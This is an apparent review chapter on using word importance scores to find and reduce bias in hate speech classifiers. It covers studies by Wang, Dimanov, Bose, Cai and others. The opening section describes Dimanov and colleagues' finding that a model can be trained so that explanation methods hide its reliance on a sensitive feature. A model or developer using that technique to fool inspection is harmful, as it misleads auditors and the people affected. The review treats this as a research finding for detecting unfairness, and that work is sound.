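Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, argue that the importance score of a sensitive feature, such as gender, does not reliably show whether a model is fair. They illustrate this with a model that does not use gender. Suppose it decides on five loan applications. Four come from men, two of whom deserve a loan, and the model decides all four correctly. The fifth comes from a woman who deserves a loan, and the model rejects her because of some other feature. Changing an applicant's gender would never change the decision, so gender has an importance score of 0, even though the model accepts 100% of the deserving men and 0% of the deserving women.

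The same can happen with text. A classifier that ignores the word "Muslim" may still flag harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about Christians, for instance because the comments about Muslims mention terrorism more often.

Developers can also train a model so that common explanation methods don't reveal its reliance on a sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues tested such models on four datasets of personal records, including income and credit data. Six explanation methods ranked the sensitive feature much lower than before this training, and accuracy fell by only about 2 to 6 points. Unfairness changed unpredictably, rising for some features and falling for others. The altered models were also more accurate than models trained without any information about the feature, which suggests the altered models still used it.

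None of these datasets contained text. A developer who applies an explanation penalty normally wants a fairer classifier, but the training procedure does not distinguish between weights that make the classifier fair and weights that only lower the importance scores, because both reduce the penalty equally.

### Which scores point to biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested the connection between importance scores and bias in hate speech detection. They used comments from news sites and a Jigsaw dataset, and looked at bias by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They trained two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text and predict its label. They also prompted three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each model, they compared up to 16 variants of importance scores, based on 11 explanation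 methods.

They first tested whether high scores point to biased predictions. They used a fixed vocabulary to find the words in a comment that name a group, and took the score with the largest absolute value among these words. They then computed the comment's individual unfairness by swapping the group, and measured how closely the two numbers were correlated. They calculated this correlation separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values.

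Gradient methods produce many numbers for each word. One kind of score is the length of the vector these numbers form, which ignores direction. The other is their mean, which keeps direction but lets positive and negative numbers cancel out. The table shows the average correlations for race on the comments from news sites.

| Importance score | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
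| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times embedding, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times embedding, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion worked best for BERT, and gradient length worked best for Qwen3-4B. Both methods worked reasonably well across models, datasets and types of bias, and on 1,000 tweets labelled for sentiment instead of hate. Means did much worse than lengths, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of correctly identifying the direction of each word's influence.

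Wang and colleagues conclude that these scores are effective for finding biased predictions. That conclusion is reasonable for BERT, but less so for Qwen3-4B, the prompted model. The correlation of 0.66 for BERT accounts for about 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, while the correlation of 0.32 for Qwen3-4B accounts for only about 10%. A site could use the scores to decide which comments people should check first, but with Qwen3-4B it would miss many of the biased predictions.

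Importance scores that more faithfully reflect how a model reaches its predictions can be worse at revealing bias. Researchers usually test faithfulness by hiding the words with the highest scores and measuring how much the prediction changes. By this test, the most faithful method on BERT was DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network. Its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with individual unfairness, well below that of attention, which was much less faithful. The two tests measure different things because the faithfulness test hides words of any kind, while the unfairness test replaces the name of one group with another. A good result on a general test of explanations is therefore no reason to trust a method to detect bias.

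### Why scores do not show which model is fairest

A developer who has trained several versions of a classifier might want to keep the one with the lowest importance scores for identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each encoder model and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by the average score of the identity terms on a small validation set, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set. For comparison, they also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the validation set, which requires no explanations.

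No explanation method consistently matched this simpler ranking, which was perfect for the prompted models. The simpler ranking also usually takes less computation, because measuring individual unfairness requires one additional run of the model for each group swapped in, whereas occlusion requires one for every word. On Qwen3-4B, an occlusion explanation took 4.2 seconds per comment.

Importance scores can be useful for comparing comments within one model, but they can mislead when used to compare models, because debiasing changes the model and therefore its scores. Suppose the average score for "Muslim" is 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in another. The second version may rely less on the word, or it may give lower scores to all words. A developer therefore cannot take a lower average score as evidence of a fairer model, which supports Dimanov and colleagues. Comparing two comments within the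 same version avoids this problem.

### What the penalty did to bias

Wang and colleagues then trained BERT and RoBERTa with an explanation penalty on the average size of the group words' scores. They chose its strength α differently from most earlier studies. For each setting they combined accuracy A with a measure of bias U, both in percent, into a single number:

H = 2 × A × (100 − U) ÷ (A + 100 − U)

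A setting with 78% accuracy and a bias of 10 points scores 83.6. One with 77% accuracy and a bias of 3 points scores 85.9, so they would keep the second even though it is slightly less accurate.

The penalty reduced bias on many measures with little or no loss of accuracy. It most clearly and consistently reduced the disparity in missed toxic comments, for race, gender and religion. For religion, it also reduced the disparities in accuracy and false positives. Penalising attention worked well for BERT, and penalising the gradient multiplied by the embedding balanced fairness and accuracy well for both models.

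The results were weaker for false positives, the main harm from overreaction. When Wang and colleagues penalised integrated gradients in BERT, the disparity in missed toxic comments between the two racial groups fell from 8.9 points to 2.1 or 3.4, depending on the version of the penalty. Individual unfairness fell from 3.6 points to 3.0 or 2.9. But the disparity in false positives rose from 1.0 point to 3.3 or 3.7. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because some figures in this comparison appear under two different measures. BERT already had similar false positive rates for the two groups, which left little room for improvement, so the experiment provides less evidence about classifiers that severely overreact to one group.

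Each of these figures also comes from a model chosen for that measure. A developer has to deploy one model, and the setting with the smallest disparity in missed comments may not have the lowest individual unfairness. The test comments came from the same source as the training comments, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on other platforms.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues combined the penalty with changes to the training data, such as adding copies of examples with the groups swapped. For race, individual unfairness was 0.5 points with the copies alone, 1.5 with one version of the penalty alone, and 0.001 with both. The last result is hard to judge because they report no accuracy for the combinations, and a useless classifier can also have an individual unfairness of 0.

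### Looking for bias after a correction

A penalty could make the remaining bias harder to find, because it suppresses the scores that reviewers look at. Wang and colleagues repeated their first test on BERT models that they had corrected for racial bias. Occlusion still identified biased predictions about as well as before, as did the lengths of the gradient and of the gradient multiplied by the embedding. Attention became much less informative, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also became somewhat less informative when the penalty had used a gradient method.

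Developers should therefore also check the result with a different score from the one in the penalty. If they train with a penalty on attention, for example, they can check with occlusion. Even then, the scores only help to find suspicious predictions within the corrected model, and don't show whether it has become fairer overall.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why their findings are more favourable than those of Dimanov and colleagues. They chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on fairness, while Dimanov and colleagues chose settings by accuracy. They also compared the scores with a measure of bias for each prediction, while Dimanov and colleagues looked only at the size of the scores. The two teams also had different aims, which is probably just as important. Wang and colleagues wanted fairer models and discarded the settings that did not produce them, while Dimanov and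 colleagues wanted to find out how misleading low scores can be.

The two results are therefore compatible. Only some of the many models with low scores for identity terms are fair, and Wang and colleagues found those by measuring fairness directly. A developer who uses the same penalty but chooses α by accuracy alone, as many studies do, could still choose an unfair model.

### A fixed vocabulary in place of a reviewer

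In all these experiments, a program used a fixed vocabulary to find the group words, so nobody had to notice that a highlighted word was a problem. The study therefore shows what importance scores can reveal about words already on a list. A reviewer reading an open-ended explanation has a harder task, and may overlook a word, misjudge it, or find one that no list contains.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the vocabulary is incomplete. They reduced the gender vocabulary from 222 words for each gender to a few pronouns such as "he" and "her", but still measured fairness with the full vocabulary. The scores identified biased predictions almost as well as before, and the penalty was only slightly less effective. This is more encouraging than the earlier experiment on misogyny, where leaving "woman" and "women" off the list made the classifier much worse. But pronouns are among the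 most common gender words, so the reduced vocabulary probably still covered a large share of the comments. No equally common words could replace the names of religions in a reduced vocabulary.

### Whether people can see the bias in an explanation

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study with six annotators and 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. The annotators first judged whether a comment was toxic. They then saw the model's prediction explained by three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to understand and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared the bias ratings with the comments' individual unfairness.

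| Explanation shown | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without the sign | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times embedding, length | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times embedding, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

With the best explanations, people could tell to some extent which predictions were biased. Four of the six people found it easier when the highlighting showed how strongly a word mattered but not in which direction. The explanation people found easiest to understand was among the least useful, so tool designers shouldn't choose a display by asking reviewers which one they like.

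The ranking is uncertain because the sample had only 48 comments. If each comment counts once, the true value behind a correlation of 0.43 could plausibly lie between about 0.17 and 0.64. The sample also contained only comments that the models had classified correctly, so it left out harmless comments that a model had wrongly flagged. The annotators rated predictions but did not mark words, so their ratings don't show whether they would have made good corrections.

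The study also lacked a group that judged the model's bias without explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that the value of an explanation is the improvement it brings to a specific decision:

value of the explanation = quality of decisions with it − quality of decisions without it

Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who already has the text and the prediction, because a program computes the explanation from these. It can help people only by getting them to use this information better, which often doesn't happen. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. For a moderation classifier, the decision could be whether a flag is wrong, or which word to mark. A site could test whether highlighting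 helps by giving it to half of its reviewers and comparing how many wrong flags each half finds.

### Language models as judges of bias

A language model could do this checking far more cheaply than people. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, whether stereotypes or biases had influenced Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race. In a second test, they asked each model for the five words that had influenced the prediction most, and counted the prediction as suspicious if one of those words named a racial group. The last row of the table shows a simple alternative, which flags the half of the predictions with the largest gradients for the group words.

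| Method | Predictions flagged | Individual unfairness of flagged predictions | Individual unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | about 2,060 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | about 2,150 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient length | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's answers to the direct question were counterproductive, and it flagged only "toxic" predictions. GPT-OSS-120B did better with the same question, but the gradients were clearly better than both. They flagged five times as many predictions as GPT-OSS-120B, and those predictions were still more biased on average.

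Both judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a recent result for stronger models points the other way. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models evaluate answers and then criticise their own evaluations for bias. This improved performance in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. The biases included preferences for made-up citations, confident wording and neat formatting, but not social bias. A model that can detect when a fake citation has biased its evaluation may not detect when the word "Muslim" has changed a prediction. A developer who wants to use a current model as a judge can test it as Wang and colleagues did, by swapping the groups and checking whether the flagged predictions change more than the others.

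### Words that stand in for a marked word

Corrections can also fail because the model starts relying on a related word. Suppose a linear model has a constant of −1 and gives "Muslim" a weight of 2.5 and "mosque" a weight of 0.2. For the harmless comment "I met my Muslim neighbour at the mosque", the sum is 1.7 and the probability of "hate" is 0.85. A reviewer marks "Muslim", and the penalty reduces its weight to 0. Since "mosque" appears in many of the same hateful training texts, the same training raises its weight to 1.8. The sum is now 0.8 and the probability 0.69, so the site still flags the comment even though the importance score of "Muslim" is 0.

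The reviewer could find "mosque" in the next round, just as crowd workers found new spurious words in each round with the newsgroup classifier. But people are not good at recognising stand-ins. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed 350 people loan applications with the predictions of a model biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants, and for others it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants in each condition also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

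The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who didn't, even if they had recognised that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it. Participants noticed the unfairness more often and approved more women when they also learned that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women.

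Loan decisions differ from reviewing a classifier because the participants could only overrule single predictions, not correct the model. Still, a reviewer who sees "mosque" or "Mohammed" highlighted may take it for an ordinary topic word. A review tool could help by showing, next to each highlighted word, how many of the comments containing it also mention Muslims.

### Dialect

Some biases are not tied to any marked word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises evidence of bias against African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of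 Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) compared six commercial and research tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, and found bias against African American expressions in most of them, even after accounting for grammar, types of words and meaning.

A dialect consists of many small features of spelling, grammar and word choice. If six of them each raise the probability of "toxic" by 0.05, together they raise it by 0.30, which can be enough to flag the text. A tool that highlights only words with a score above 0.1, as IFAN does, would highlight none of them. Even if it highlighted all six words, the reviewer would have no good way to mark them, because none of them is wrong by itself.

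Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several automatic methods against both kinds of bias on 86,000 tweets. One method trains the full model alongside a simple model that uses only the suspicious features, such as swear words, so that the full model learns to rely on other features. This made the classifier much less likely to flag harmless tweets with swear words. But relying less on swear words apparently led it to rely more on ordinary identity terms, since the false positive rate for tweets with those terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

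Dialect bias was even harder to reduce. The debiased models still flagged tweets in African American English disproportionately, and were still more likely to flag tweets by Black authors than by white ones. Zhou and colleagues had more success changing the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If the classifier classified the translation as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A model trained on the new labels had less dialect and racial bias.

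Some bias comes from the training labels, and correcting words cannot fix it. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect, so some of the labels were wrong. A reviewer who finds a mislabelled tweet does more good by correcting its label than by marking its words. However, Zhou and colleagues used a biased classifier for their relabelling, which they present only as a proof of concept.

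Highlighting can be more informative if it extends to the training data. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, first find the training texts that most influenced a prediction and then highlight the words responsible for that influence. In a hate speech classifier, this showed that the model associated exclamation marks with toxicity. They also tested the method on word overlap between two sentences, in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting the important words of the test sentences does not reveal the overlap. The best version of their method showed the pattern in 81% of cases, compared with 17% for random highlighting. They did not test the method on dialect.

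### Tests that need no explanation

The surest way to check whether a word matters is to change it and see whether the model's prediction changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend this as the last step for every suspected false association. One sentiment classifier they tested relied on ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews. Deleting the rating reversed 9% of the predictions, but replacing it with its opposite reversed 34%. Occlusion deletes words, so it can miss an effect that a replacement reveals.

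A swap test applies this to social groups, and individual unfairness is its usual measure. The test works for any classifier, including a commercial service, and its result does not depend on how an explanation method computes its scores. But the result does depend on which words the developer swaps. In the example with the mosque, replacing only "Muslim" with "Christian" does not change the probability after the correction, because the weight of "Muslim" is 0. Replacing "mosque" with "church" as well lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.27, if the model gives "church" no weight. Some swaps also produce nonsense, such as "Christians fast during Ramadan", and the model's output for these is weak evidence about bias.

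A swap test also cannot detect the unfairness in Dimanov and colleagues' loan example, where changing the woman's gender would not have helped her. Only the error rates for each group show it. In a realistic example from Wang and colleagues' study, a BERT classifier trained on comments about religion had disparities of 5.8 points in false positives and 30.9 points in missed toxic comments. The classifier would have seemed almost fair on the swap test alone, because swapping the group changed the probability by only 1.3 points on average.

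Missed hate speech is also the harm that reviewers of explanations are least likely to notice. A wrongly flagged comment usually contains a highlighted word that looks out of place. When the model misses a hateful comment, the cause is often a word or phrase that it gave too little weight, so the explanation doesn't highlight it. In Resende's example, Perspective API rated a statement ending "The police murder us." as more toxic than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully." Rating the first too high and the second too low both harm Black people, but only the first statement contains an obvious word to correct.

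Developers need both error rates because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained some BERT models only on ordinary posts and others on a mix of ordinary posts and copies that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the label. They tested the models on tweets that mention a group and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases.

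| Task and test | Training data | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | Ordinary posts | 60 | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, tweets | With edited copies | 65 | 43% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Ordinary posts | 67 | 24% | 35% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | With edited copies | 88 | 8% | 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | Ordinary posts | 57 | 16% | 64% |
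| Sexism, tweets | With edited copies | 65 | 37% | 33% |

F1 rose every time, but on real tweets the models also flagged more harmless posts. For sexism, the false positive rate more than doubled. Many of the edits changed an identity term, and Sen and colleagues think this taught the models to treat the term itself as a sign of hate. On HateCheck, both error rates for hate speech fell, so testing on it alone would have suggested that the models flagged fewer harmless posts. Its short, clear sentences, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", are easier to classify than real posts.

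Measuring error rates for each group requires labelled comments about that group, and small samples can be misleading. With 100 harmless comments per group and a false positive rate of 10%, a difference of about 8 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. This may be why Wang and colleagues could not predict which model would have the smallest disparities on the test set, even when they measured them directly on a few hundred validation comments. The swap test needs fewer comments because it compares each one with an altered copy of itself, so it suits frequent checks during a review. A site needs a larger labelled sample before it puts the corrected model into use.

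## Finding the words automatically, without human review

Fixed lists miss words and human review takes time, so several teams have looked for training methods that use neither. One method discourages the model from relying heavily on any single word. Two others identify which words cause errors during training and correct only for those. Researchers have also begun using large language models instead of people to find or mark the words.

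### Spreading attention over the whole text

In each layer of BERT, attention weights set how much a word draws on the other words in the text. Attanasio and colleagues argue that words which draw on very little of the text are the ones most likely to cause bias. They measure how widely a word spreads its attention by the entropy of its weights:

H = −Σ a × log a

Here a is the share of attention that the word gives to each word in the text, including itself. If "Muslim" in "As a Muslim woman, I agree" spread its attention evenly over all six words, its entropy would be log 6, or 1.79. With 95% on itself and 1% on each of the others, the entropy would be 0.28. (The researchers first even out the weights with a softmax, which raises the second figure to 1.70, so the actual differences are much smaller.)

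The training loss rewards high entropy:

L = L′ − α × Σ H(layer)

L′ is the classification loss, and H(layer) is the average entropy of all words in one layer. The sum covers every layer, so the model cannot satisfy it by changing only the top one, as it could with the attention penalty that Ferreira and colleagues tested. No word has a target score, so nobody has to choose any words.

The table compares this method with plain BERT and with a penalty on a list of identity terms. AUC is for template sentences that contain identity terms, and F1 is for hateful tweets.

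| Dataset | AUC: plain BERT | AUC: list | AUC: entropy | F1: plain BERT | F1: list | F1: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 70 | 60 | 71 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 84 | 82 | 85 |
| Hate against various groups, English | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 70 | 86 | 92 |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. There, the entropy method reduced bias at least as much as the list did and, unlike the list, did not reduce F1. Its results also varied much less between training runs. On a stricter test of overreaction, which compares harmless sentences containing one identity term with hateful sentences containing others, the list did slightly better (0.77 against 0.75, with plain BERT at 0.67). Plain BERT and the list penalty both labelled a tweet from a victim of rape and harassment as misogynous, while the entropy method classified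 it correctly.

The Italian scores are all worse than guessing, so they show no useful reduction in bias. In the dataset in the last row, 88% of the test tweets are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every test tweet would reach an F1 of about 94, higher than the 92 reported.

The same measure can produce a list of words for a person to check. Attanasio and colleagues ran an ordinary trained classifier over its training texts, averaged each word's entropy, and listed the words with the lowest values. The English misogyny list includes "girls", "stupid", "shut", "trying" and several obscene insults. "Girls" is an identity term, "trying" is a spurious word, and the insults are often good reasons for the label, but the entropy method pushes the model to rely less on all of them. Attanasio and colleagues recommend using such a list as a starting point for finding problems, and warn against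 building a new model from it alone.

### Learning from errors on another site

In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022), Bose, Aletras and colleagues look for words that mislead a classifier when it is used on a new site. For example, a classifier trained elsewhere flagged "Women are goddesses" because of the word "women".

The search runs after every pass through the training data. The program first ranks words by their average importance in the training texts that the model classifies as hateful, and keeps the top 500. It then runs the model on labelled texts from the new site. From each harmless text that the model wrongly flags, it takes the highest-scoring words, which make up between 10% and 40% of the text. It drops any word that also scores highly in a correctly flagged text, and any word outside the top 500. During the next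 pass, an explanation penalty pushes the scores of the remaining words towards 0. A matching search covers hateful texts that the model misses.

This procedure doesn't need anyone to review explanations, but someone still has to label about 1,000 texts from the new site. At the 12 seconds per post that Yao and colleagues measured, labelling them takes more than three hours.

Bose and colleagues tested it on all six pairings of three datasets, training on one dataset and testing on another. The table gives the average macro F1 for three kinds of importance score. "Scaled attention" multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLIFT traces how the output differs from the output for a blank input.

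| Importance score | No penalty | Fixed list | Automatic words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 57.3 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 |

Penalising the automatically found words raised F1 by between 1.1 and 1.6 points over no penalty, and worked better than the fixed list with two of the three scores. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 5.5 points for a single pairing. Replacing the words with a mask instead of penalising them raised F1 by less than one point on average. The researchers measured only F1, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier became fairer to any group.

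When the classifier was moved from tweets to sentences that people had written to be difficult to classify, the words selected in the first round included names for groups of people ("feminist", "africans" and "females"), but also an insult ("idiots") and ordinary words such as "resources" and "move". "Feminist" was selected in all six rounds, and "idiots" only in the first. The search for words that led the classifier to miss hateful texts found "hitler" and "plague", which had counted towards classifying a text as harmless.

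The rule can miss identity terms. If "Muslim" scores highly in a hateful post that the model correctly flags, the program drops the word, even if it also caused many wrong flags. This lets the model keep using helpful words such as insults, but it can also leave the model's strongest overreactions uncorrected.

### Detecting misused words during training

The misuse detector that Cai and colleagues developed needs no labels beyond those in the training data. It starts with a simple count for each word, the false positive proportion:

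FPP = wrongly flagged harmless texts with the word ÷ all texts with the word

The program updates this proportion every 50 training steps. A word becomes a candidate if its proportion exceeds 65% in at least seven of the ten most recent records. The proportion alone cannot show that a word caused the errors, because a harmless word that always appears next to "Muslim" has the same proportion. The program therefore uses sampling and occlusion to compute importance scores for the candidates, and keeps the words whose scores average more than 0.45. Computing these scores for the whole vocabulary would take too long, but the candidates make up only about 0.2% of it.

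Training has three stages of 1,000 steps each. In the first, BERT trains normally while the detector collects words. In the second, the loss includes a penalty on those words:

L = L′ + α × Σ |prediction − label| × s(w)²

The middle factor is 0 for a correctly classified text, so the penalty applies only to texts the model misclassifies. In the third stage, the model trains normally again without the penalty, because the researchers suspected that a constant penalty prevents it from finding the best solution.

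The test set contained 2,755 Gab posts, of which 264 were hateful. The error counts below are calculated from the models' average accuracy and recall over ten runs.

| Training | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 224 | 108 | 48.6 |
| Penalty on the fixed list | 246 | 117 | 44.9 |
| Detector with three stages | 176 | 125 | 48.0 |

Compared with plain BERT, the detector prevented about 48 wrong flags but caused the model to miss 17 more hateful posts. It led to fewer wrong flags than the fixed list did, but slightly more missed hateful posts. The false positive proportion for the words it selected fell almost to zero and stayed low after the penalty ended, although the importance scores rose again slightly.

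The detector selected identity terms that the fixed list had missed, but it also selected "nazi", "terrorist", "racist", "traitor" and "fucking". Cai and colleagues defend these choices on the grounds that a model that is too sensitive to "nazi" may flag discussions of history. This is a good reason to select "nazi" when it appears in a wrongly flagged post, but it also means that the detector finds every kind of overreaction by the model, not only bias against groups.

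The detector's formula also makes it miss the words most strongly associated with hate in the training data. Suppose 100 posts contain "homosexual", 80 of them are hateful, and the model flags all 100. The model has wrongly flagged every harmless post with the word, yet the false positive proportion is only 20%, far below the threshold of 65%. No word can reach that threshold if more than 35% of the posts containing it are hateful. If 85% of the posts containing "Muslim" are hateful, as in the running example, the proportion can never exceed 15%.

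### How often people agree with the automatic choice

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked people to check words that a program had flagged as spurious. The program looks for words whose meaning shifts when a language model learns a classification task. Before training on toxic comments, the words most similar to "Canada" in the model were "Spain", "Australia" and other places. After training, they included "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "idiots". The program scores each word by how differently a classifier rates the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training.

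Three people then looked at each of the highest-scoring words, along with the task, and decided by majority whether the word was "causally related to the labels". The table shows how often they also judged a word spurious when the program had marked it as spurious.

| Dataset | Top 10 words | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 50% | 45% | 43% |
| Film reviews | 60% | 50% | 53% |
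| Product reviews | 50% | 40% | 40% |

An earlier method, which needs several datasets for the same task, reached 32% to 40% on film reviews. But words picked at random from a dictionary would probably do better than both methods, because most words have nothing to do with toxicity or praise. The program finds words that training has changed, such as "Canada", but it cannot identify which changes are mistakes. If a developer penalised its top 50 words for toxic comments, more than half of them would be words that people consider valid reasons for the label.

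The human judgments are also open to dispute. The annotators classed "monkeys" and "animals" as unrelated to toxicity, though both words are common in dehumanising insults. They judged each word on its own, so they could not see how people had used it.

### What a person adds

Suppose that 85% of the comments containing "Muslim" are hateful, and so are 85% of those containing "idiot". The two words predict the label equally well, so a model trained only to reduce its error should use both. No statistic computed from these comments can distinguish the two words, but people can, because they know that "idiot" is an insult and "Muslim" is not. They are judging which evidence a classifier may legitimately use, and they can reject a word even if it predicts the label accurately.

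Labeled data from another site can help a program find only some of the words a classifier should not rely on. "Football" predicts abuse in the dataset of sexist tweets but not outside it, so a program can discover from new labels that the association was accidental. The association between "Muslim" and hate may persist because hatred of Muslims exists on many sites. A program may therefore miss this word, even though a harmless comment about Muslims should not be classified as hate on any site.

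Cai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misuse, wrong decisions for wrong reasons and right decisions for wrong reasons. Their detector covers only the first because a program without outside information cannot tell a right decision made for wrong reasons from a justified one. A human reviewer sometimes can, for example when a model correctly flags a threat against Muslims but the explanation shows that it did so almost entirely because of the word "Muslim" and gave the threat itself no weight.

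The detector also depends indirectly on human judgment, since it can identify a wrong flag only if someone has labelled the comment harmless. When the labels are biased, as with tweets in African American English, wrong flags count as correct, so the detector cannot learn from these errors.

A developer could combine the two approaches by having a program propose words and a person cross out the legitimate ones. The detector found 32 words on Gab, which would take about ten minutes to check at the 18 seconds per word that Wu and colleagues' participants needed. The resulting list would still treat each word the same way in every sentence.

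### Language models that propose the words

Language models learn from human writing which words name groups and which are insults, so they could supply some of this outside knowledge. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns, then tests whether a classifier relies on them. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested did poorly at a different task, judging single predictions for bias.

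The language model reads batches of comments from news sites without their labels. It describes patterns that should not matter for toxicity, and writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any comment. In the main experiment it produced 1,695 patterns. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty programs, which left 223. They kept those that were statistically associated with a label in two separate halves of the data, and selected the ten best.

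An association in the data does not prove that the classifier uses a pattern. The researchers had GPT-4o edit comments to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second language model checked the edits. If the edits clearly lowered the classifier's probability of "toxic", the researchers counted the pattern as one the classifier relied on.

Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered all of the eight groups that human annotators had labelled in this dataset except "male" and "female". Ramponi and Tonelli used pointwise mutual information, a statistic based on word counts, which lacks the knowledge that the language model added. Ranking by that statistic gave only insults in the top ten and found none of the groups.

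Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of BERT on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without each pattern. The lowest accuracy among 16 sets of comments (toxic and harmless for each of the eight groups) rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used human labels for the groups had reached a lowest accuracy of 70.1%. With the word statistics, the lowest accuracy was 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical filtering.

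With a different training method, the language model's patterns did worse than the word statistics (66.0% against 69.3%). That classifier relied less on identity terms. For all eight groups, it was more accurate on harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

The ten patterns also included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points, more than removing any of the identity terms, which lowered it by 43 to 52 points. The test confirms that the classifier relies on insults, but not that this reliance is a mistake, because removing "idiot" may also make the comment less toxic, in which case the probability should fall.

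For film reviews, the language model also proposed relevant words as spurious, such as "excellent" and "terrible", but the test found that the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns with enough examples. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words are what the task measures. Insults are likewise largely what the task measures in toxic comments, yet there the test confirmed the pattern. A person reading the ten patterns could have quickly crossed out the insults.

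### Rationales written by language models

Other researchers have asked language models for reasons instead of suspicious patterns. *HARE* (2023) trains classifiers on step-by-step explanations that a language model writes either from scratch or from human annotations. The version that uses human annotations reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for training on the annotations alone, according to the summary by Eilertsen and colleagues. Because that version still needs the annotations, its result shows that a language model can add to human reasons, but not that it can replace them. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (2024), Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the rationales directly from a language model, and their classifier kept most of its performance.

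*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) compared the words that language models marked as hateful with those that people marked. The table gives the overlap as an F1 score from 0 to 1. The last row is for LIME explanations of a smaller classifier trained only with labels.

| Source of the marks | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
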